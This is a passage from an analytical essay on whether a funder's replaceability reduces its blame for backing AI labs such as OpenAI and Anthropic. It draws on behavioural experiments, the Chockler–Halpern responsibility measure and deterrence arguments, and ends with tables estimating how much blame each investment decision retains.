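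The promise to refuse if the others do would therefore help most in the example, but it also carries the most legal risk. Even offering it in public could count as an invitation to collude. It is safer for each firm to announce its own policy, or for the firms to lobby together for a law that binds all of them, since US courts generally protect joint lobbying. The US government can also sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Competition law is therefore a partial answer to the complaint that the funders never agreed to hold back, but not to the complaint that none of them refused alone or asked for a rule.

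### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else will do the harm anyway. Falk and colleagues offered 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, €10 each if they agreed to have a mouse gassed. 124 of them decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. The money was taken by 46.0% of those deciding alone and 58.6% of those in groups, and no group saved its mice. The difference is only just significant (*p* = 0.04), but group members who thought their choice was less likely to be decisive were clearly more willing to take the money. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, but the subjects learned this only afterwards.

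A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves and gave up the donation. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups chose again, that share rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone barely changed. The payoff example predicts this rise, since people in the groups learned from each round to expect less of one another.

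Half of the 481 took turns and could see what earlier members had chosen. Those who went first behaved much like people deciding alone, and 43.3% of them kept the money. But once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the €10. Microsoft in 2019 was more like someone who went first, and the investors who joined OpenAI's rounds from 2024 were more like those who followed.

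In their main experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had 381 people in Amsterdam trade in markets of five buyers and five sellers, where each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The profit from each trade shrank as trading went on, until buyer and seller had only €0.20 to share. In one version each trader could make a single trade, and in another up to three, so a trader who held back reduced the total number of trades. In the third, any trader could make all 15 trades, so anyone who held back could be replaced.

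| Market | Trades, as a share of what purely selfish traders would make | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| One trade each | 75.5% | 16% |
| Up to three each | 78.3% | 32% |
| No individual limit | 99% | 83% |

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the unlimited market was worse only because the least scrupulous traders could take it over. They built markets only from people with middling concern for the donation, and those markets were just as selfish. In the published version of 2024, they also changed what traders believed by showing them figures from earlier sessions. Traders who saw that many others had been active traded more themselves, which is good evidence that expecting others to trade makes people trade more. However, traders' estimates of how likely their own choice was to be decisive were unrelated to their estimates of how many others would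 try to trade. Many people may not have a clear idea of how replaceable they are.

The studies disagree about whether social norms weaken the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports a series of experiments on whether people take a selfish action more readily when someone else could take it instead. It concludes that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the effect of the excuse. The 2017 working paper made the stronger claim that people do not use the excuse at all where a norm classes the action as immoral. The later caution is sensible, because the Amsterdam traders ignored a norm they recognised. On average, they rated cancelling a donation for €1 as socially inappropriate, whichever market they had traded in.

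Suggesting the excuse to people can also change their choices. In a preliminary draft, *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) analysed 2,369 people in Germany who chose between a cheap flight and a more expensive train ride from Munich to Paris. The trips were hypothetical, but for a random fifth of participants, a cheap choice earned them real money and a green one led to a real donation to cut emissions. Telling people that someone else might take the seat raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with a control group. The message had a similar but statistically weaker effect on a choice of T-shirts and no significant effect on a choice of apples. It also raised people's estimates of how many others would fly.

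A different group read that the seat might stay empty and go to waste, and their share rose by 12.1 points. The two messages contradict each other about what would happen to the seat if they didn't fly, yet both encouraged people to fly. This suggests that some people who use the replacement excuse want permission more than they want to know what would happen without them.

### From students to companies

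These experiments show that people are more willing to do harm when they believe others will do it anyway, and that this belief can spread through a group, but they can't show that this happened at Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Most subjects were students deciding anonymously, within minutes, over small sums. A company's board has months to decide, expert advice, a reputation to protect and duties to shareholders. It can also talk to the lab and observe its rivals, so it may judge more accurately whether someone else would provide the funding.

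Accurate beliefs would not necessarily make companies behave better. The Bonn subjects greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, and Falk and colleagues estimate that they would have behaved worse had they known the true chance. The harm in the laboratory was also certain and the only benefit was cash, whereas the harm from funding AI is disputed and the products are useful. A manager who doubts that funding AI does any harm doesn't need the excuse that someone else would have funded it.

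The experiments also cannot show whether the excuse is a good one. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

The funders' internal documents would be better evidence if they showed that executives had doubts about harm and set them aside because a rival was waiting. In the Microsoft emails from 2018, executives thought a rival was waiting, but their worries were commercial, not about harm.

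## How much replaceability should reduce blame

Someone can reject replaceability as a complete defence and still think a firm deserves less blame if a rival was ready to provide the funding instead. The size of the reduction matters, because a 5% reduction would barely weaken the case against a funder, while a 95% reduction would nearly defeat it.

### Justification, excuse or mitigation

Replaceability can justify a deal only for people who judge acts by their consequences alone, and only if another funder would almost certainly have done as much harm. If a substitute was less certain or would have done less harm, the deal still adds to the expected harm, and a small share of a large harm can outweigh the funder's profit.

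Replaceability is weaker as an excuse, because a funder with a rival waiting to invest can still refuse and still knows what it is funding. The closest a funder comes to an excuse is an honest mistake about whether a rival was ready to invest.

That leaves mitigation, which comes in degrees and so needs some kind of measure.

### Counting the changes that would make an act decisive

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed such a measure. They start with an election that Mr. B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter made a difference, yet each seems partly responsible for the victory, though less so than if the vote had been 6–5. They define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

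1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's act became decisive. In the 6–5 vote, every vote for Mr. B is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of his voters has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote were 1,001–0, the figure would be 1/501. Anyone whose act did not help cause the outcome scores 0.

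Suppose that in 2019 Amazon was ready to fund OpenAI on the same terms as Microsoft. One change, Amazon no longer being ready, would make Microsoft's money decisive, so Microsoft's responsibility for any harm is 1/2. If Google was ready as well, two things would have to change, and Microsoft's responsibility is 1/3. Amazon and Google each have a responsibility of 0 because they gave OpenAI no money.

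However, the figure of 1/2 depends on how one describes the case. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock would have. If the description covers only who threw, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2. If it also covers whose rock hit, one can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that this is a strange thing to hold fixed, since Billy never misses. If one doesn't allow it, her responsibility is 1/2 again. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later review of the measure, also makes Suzy's score depend on which combinations of facts one allows.

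The same choice arises for Microsoft. If we imagine Microsoft refusing but hold fixed that Amazon never paid, Microsoft is fully responsible. But that contradicts the assumption that Amazon would have paid if Microsoft had refused. People who think only actual events should count will want to hold Amazon's non-payment fixed anyway, while those who think replaceability matters will object. The formula can't settle this dispute, because we have to decide what to hold fixed before we can use it.

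The size of each contribution causes another problem. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each contribution a weight. An agent's responsibility is then its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weights of the contributions that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent. If Amazon's $4 billion and Google's $2 billion were each enough for Anthropic in late 2023, Amazon's responsibility is 2/3 and Google's is 1/3, which seems fair. But if SoftBank really offered OpenAI $10 billion before 2019, Microsoft's responsibility for its $1 billion investment falls to 1/11. It is hard to see why the wealth of an investor that never paid should reduce Microsoft's responsibility.

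Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter to moral blame. They also note that American law on civil wrongs often takes a different approach. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Philosophers don't agree on a better measure. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, argues that leading theories of causation miss differences between people's contributions that matter when we judge them.

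### A measure that can fall to zero

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives replaceability more weight than Chockler and Halpern's measure does. Its calculation of blame starts with how much more likely the act made the outcome than some alternative would have. If OpenAI had a 47% chance of getting comparable funding elsewhere in 2019, Microsoft's investment raised the chance of such funding by 53 percentage points, so Microsoft's blame starts at 0.53. If comparable funding had been certain, Microsoft's blame would start at 0, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 1/2.

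The result is then multiplied by (*N* − *c*)/*N*, where *c* is how much worse the alternative would have been for the agent and *N* is a number, larger than any value of *c*, that sets how much allowance to make for such sacrifices. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, Bob is hardly to blame for Tom's death. If Microsoft had refused OpenAI in 2019, it would have lost some future cloud revenue and perhaps its best chance of catching up with Google, but the refusal would not have threatened the company, so any allowance should be small.

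A waiting rival can also make refusal more expensive, because the rival gains the customer. But a firm that cites this cost is claiming that competition forced it to invest, and it should not also count the same rival as a reason why refusing would have changed nothing.

### What the firm believed when it acted

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on the facts, from blame, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. An agent's blame is its average responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets is fully responsible for the prisoner's death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

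If Microsoft thought in 2019 that there was a 47% chance of one equal substitute, its blame was

0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 1/2 ≈ 0.77.

The firm's blame was 1 if it was sure that nobody else would pay, and 1/2 if it was sure that Amazon would. If *p* is the chance of a single substitute, the formula simplifies to 1 − *p*/2. This gives half the weight to the fact that the firm paid and half to the expected difference its payment made. The even split follows from the formula, and Chockler and Halpern offer no separate moral argument for it.

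The firm's beliefs about harm can matter far more than whether a competitor would have invested. Microsoft has no responsibility in situations where no harm follows, so if it reasonably thought that funding OpenAI had only a 10% chance of leading to serious harm, its blame falls from 0.77 to about 0.08. A funder that wants to reduce its blame would therefore do better to show that it looked carefully at the risks and found them small than to show that a competitor was ready to invest.

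A firm's actual beliefs may also be the wrong basis for judging its blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that he didn't know was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what he believed, the doctor is not to blame, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger and checked. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* makes the same point about a driver who causes an accident after assuming that the risk was low. The point also applies to a company that assumes, without checking, that a rival would pay.

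### When more people are willing to do harm

The most serious objection to Chockler and Halpern's measure is that it lowers an agent's responsibility whenever more bystanders become willing to do the same harm. An assassin has a responsibility of 1/2 if one colleague is ready to replace him, 1/10 if nine are, and 1/100 if 99 are, although he does the same thing each time. His colleagues' readiness to kill reflects badly on them, so it is odd that it should reduce his responsibility.

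Nobody else takes on the responsibility he loses, because his colleagues did not kill anyone and so score 0. Responsibility need not add up to a fixed total, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same death. But on this measure, the more firms are eager to fund something harmful, the less responsible each of them is. This is the circle of excuses again, except that each excuse is now partial instead of complete. Parfit's two gunmen, for example, would each get half the blame of a lone killer.

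One fix is to cap the reduction in blame, for example at one half. Once substitutes have halved the firm's blame, additional ones cannot lower it further.

Swenson (2019), in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, offers a more radical repair, which separates how much blame people deserve from what they deserve it for. In one of his cases, John sees a child drowning and could easily try to save them, but doesn't bother. Sharks he doesn't know about would have killed him before he reached the child. Jane does the same on a beach without sharks. Swenson thinks that Jane is to blame for the child's death and John is not, because John could not have prevented it. But he thinks they deserve the same amount of blame, because both believed they could save the child and neither tried.

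On this view, an unknown substitute would not make Microsoft less blameworthy, but Microsoft would be to blame only for choosing to fund OpenAI, not for the harm that followed. Swenson thinks this distinction still affects who should pay for damage. If Neal and Chris both recklessly fire rockets into the air and only Neal's burns down a house, they deserve equal blame, but it is more fitting for Neal to compensate the owner.

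Swenson's view fits cases of luck well, but it implies that when two people break a window at the same moment, neither is to blame for the broken window, because neither could have saved it alone. It is also less useful for judging a funder that knew a rival was ready to invest. That funder made a different choice from one that expected to be decisive, so it may deserve less blame even if luck has no effect on blame.

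### How people judge replaceable helpers

Psychologists have tested whether people discount responsibility in this way. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose that people imagine the contributor saying no and judge how likely someone else would have been to step in. Their model calculates this likelihood in the same way as the earlier chance that at least one of several firms would fund a laboratory, except that each replacement can have its own chance of being available. The model predicts that people hold a contributor less responsible when a replacement is more likely.

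Participants read about a village where building a ship took one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The ship always got built, and participants rated each helper's responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Half the participants rated gears in a working machine instead. Each of the three experiments had 100 participants. The last column below gives the fitted model's estimate of how far a person's rating would fall if finding a replacement went from impossible to certain.

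| Experiment | What varied | Correlation between model and average ratings (people; gears) | Modelled rating of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of possible replacements, from none to three | 0.99; 0.96 | 88 to 60 |
| 2 | Number of replacements and how busy each was | 0.91; 0.92 | 77 to 64 |
| 3 | The same, and how busy the actual helper was | 0.92; 0.98 | 75 to 59, for a busy helper |

The first experiment could not distinguish this model from Chockler and Halpern's, because both predict that each extra replacement matters less than the one before. The second experiment could distinguish them. A helper with four busy replacements got an average rating of 69.5, compared with 63.3 for one with four readily available replacements, so the number of replacements was not all that mattered to participants. In the third experiment, participants did not hold helpers less responsible for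 having been likely to help. They clearly held gears more responsible when the gears had been likely to help, but the direction of the effect for people was uncertain. This suggests that a funder's eagerness to invest would not reduce its blame.

The high correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they look, because the researchers tuned its probabilities to the same average ratings they used to test it. Of the 50 people who rated craftspeople in the first experiment, 18 gave ratings that better fitted a simpler model in which replacements make no difference.

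*Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2025) corrects the claim that participants were randomly assigned to rate people or gears. In each experiment, the first 50 participants rated people and the next 50 rated gears. This weakens any comparison between people and gears, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. It affects the main result much less, because each participant rated helpers with different numbers of replacements.

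The experiments also tested only good outcomes. Wu and Gerstenberg predict the same pattern for blame and cite earlier work that suggests it. But Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) caution that a judgement about who caused an outcome is not automatically a judgement about who is to blame. For example, someone who rates a tailor at 60 may only mean that tailors were easy to find.

Even a perfect experiment on blame would show only what people think, and they might be wrong. Most people once accepted practices that almost everyone now condemns. But moral philosophers test their principles against judgements about particular cases, such as the assassin with a second assassin waiting, so a stable pattern of judgement is some evidence about blame. In these experiments, certainty that someone else would have done the same lowered the modelled rating of a person by between a sixth and a third.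 That gives some support to the view that replaceability reduces blame, but little to the view that it removes blame entirely.

An early funder may deserve more blame than later ones. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found in three experiments that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence what others do, and more still to those who know they can. Microsoft's 2019 investment helped make OpenAI the company that later investors wanted to fund. If Microsoft foresaw this effect, that is a reason to blame it more than the later investors.

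### What the companies thought at the time

There is little evidence of what the funders believed. Published accounts do not show that Microsoft thought in 2019 that another firm would put in the $1 billion, since its earlier fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon concerned discounted computing. Nadella's testimony suggests that Microsoft did not think so, although he gave it seven years later.

There is even less evidence about Google and Amazon, but some facts were public. Amazon had announced its investment in Anthropic a month before Google promised its own in October 2023, so Google had good evidence that Anthropic would be funded anyway. Amazon had weaker evidence in September, because earlier investors had put in hundreds of millions of dollars, not billions. It is not known whether either company took this into account.

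The defence is weaker if the firm came to believe only after investing that someone else would have funded the lab. That belief cannot have influenced the decision, so it doesn't show what the firm was willing to do. A firm facing criticism also has a motive to remember that rivals were waiting. And some of the later evidence, such as SoftBank's and Amazon's enthusiasm for OpenAI, exists only because of the original investment.

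If a document emerged later showing that Amazon had approved the same deal in 2019, it would change our view of how much harm Microsoft's choice caused. On Swenson's view, that could affect whether Microsoft should compensate anyone, but not how much blame it deserves.

### Credit and blame at the same date

If Nadella is right that nobody else would have taken the risk in 2019, Microsoft deserves more of the credit for whatever good came of its money, but that money also made a large difference to any harm. Microsoft has not publicly claimed that it was replaceable, but anyone who defended it by making that claim about 2019 would have to reject Nadella's.

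Critics also can't deny Microsoft credit for ChatGPT on the ground that Amazon would have paid for it, and then treat Microsoft's money as the reason the race began. The formal measures treat credit and blame alike. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* uses the same calculation for good outcomes and calls the result praiseworthiness.

A firm can consistently claim credit and deny blame in a few ways:

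- **Different dates.** Microsoft could have been irreplaceable in 2019 and easy to replace in 2024.
- **Different contributions.** In January 2023, others could probably have matched Microsoft's money but not its computing power.
- **Different outcomes.** A funder might say that any rival would have paid for the same models but that only it insisted on safety. This needs evidence that the substitute would have been worse, and for Microsoft there is very little.

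Motives can also affect credit and blame differently. A company that invests to earn cloud revenue deserves little moral praise for the benefits, even if it was the only willing backer, because it was not aiming at them. It can still be blamed for harm that it should have foreseen. Wu and Gerstenberg also cite research in which people's judgements of blame were more extreme than their judgements of praise. These differences do not depend on replaceability, which should raise or lower credit and blame together.

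### Blame as a deterrent

Smart thought that people should judge blame by its effects. If he was right, they can have a reason to blame a funder even if its own refusal would have changed nothing.

In the earlier example of three firms deciding whether to fund a laboratory, a firm that expects another to fund it gets −10 by refusing and −6 by funding, so it funds. If public blame lowers each funder's payoff by 5, funding is worth −11, and the firm does better to refuse even if it is certain that others will fund. All three refuse, and the harm does not occur.

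If the public instead halves its blame whenever another firm was ready to fund, the penalty falls to 2.5 and funding is worth −8.5, so a firm that expects the others to fund will fund too. The discount brings back the bad outcome because it lowers the penalty just when firms are tempted to follow one another. This is a strong argument against announcing such a discount in advance, even if it would be fair to each firm.

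Some evidence suggests that people respond to the excuse in this way. Danzer and Holzmann found that the excuse affected what people chose, changed how socially acceptable they thought selfish choices were, and lowered the moral burden of making them.

Deterrence has limits as a reason for blame. It makes sense only if the funding was harmful on balance, because the same penalty would also discourage useful investment. It has to influence most of the possible funders, and a sovereign wealth fund may care less about criticism in the American press than Microsoft does. It also works better for computing power in 2026, which few companies can supply, than for money, which many can. Finally, it gives people a reason to express blame without showing that the firm deserves it.

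### The main decisions compared

Replaceability should reduce the blame for these deals by a limited amount at most. A substitute who was certain to invest might lower blame by between a sixth, the low end of the experimental results, and a half, the limit suggested above. On that assumption, Microsoft's blame falls by 8% to 24% for its 2019 investment and by 14% to 43% for its January 2023 investment. Even these reductions assume that Microsoft had evidence of a substitute at the time.

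The percentages in the table show how much of a funder's blame would remain after accounting for replaceability, based on the earlier estimates of the chance of a substitute. They apply to cases where the harm was real, there was at most one substitute, the substitute would have done equal harm, and the funder's beliefs matched the evidence. Kutz's account doesn't reduce blame for replaceability, so his column instead shows how closely the funder joined in the laboratory's work.

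| Decision | Only the difference made counts | Chockler and Halpern | Taking part (Kutz) | Blame as a deterrent | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2019: $1 billion | 53% | 77% | Close: built a supercomputer and licensed the technology | Useful: few firms could have replaced it | A comparable substitute was slightly less likely than not |
| Microsoft, March 2021: up to $2 billion | 40% | 70% | Close | Limited while the deal was private | Thin evidence; rivals may not have known about the deal |
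| Microsoft, January 2023: $10 billion | 15% for the money, more for the computing | 58% for the money, more for the computing | Close | Useful only if it also reaches investment funds | ChatGPT had attracted other investors, but Azure had exclusive rights |
| Google, February 2023: $300 million | 10% | 55% | Moderate: investor and cloud supplier without control | Little use: venture funds could have paid | The sum was small for the market of that winter |
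| Amazon or Google, late 2023: up to $4 billion and $2 billion | 20% for each; 65% for both together | 60% for each | Moderate to close: Anthropic agreed to build models on Amazon's chips | Useful if it reaches both | Each was the other's best substitute |
| Amazon, November 2024: a further $4 billion | 15% | 58% | Moderate to close | Some use | Google and investment funds were both interested |
| Any one investor, 2026: money only | Close to 0% | 50%, or less with several substitutes | Weak for those who only bought shares | Little use: too many investors | Investors had plenty of money to offer |
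| Google or Amazon, 2026: computing for Anthropic | 60% | 80% | Moderate to close | Most useful: very few suppliers | Spare capacity on this scale was scarce |
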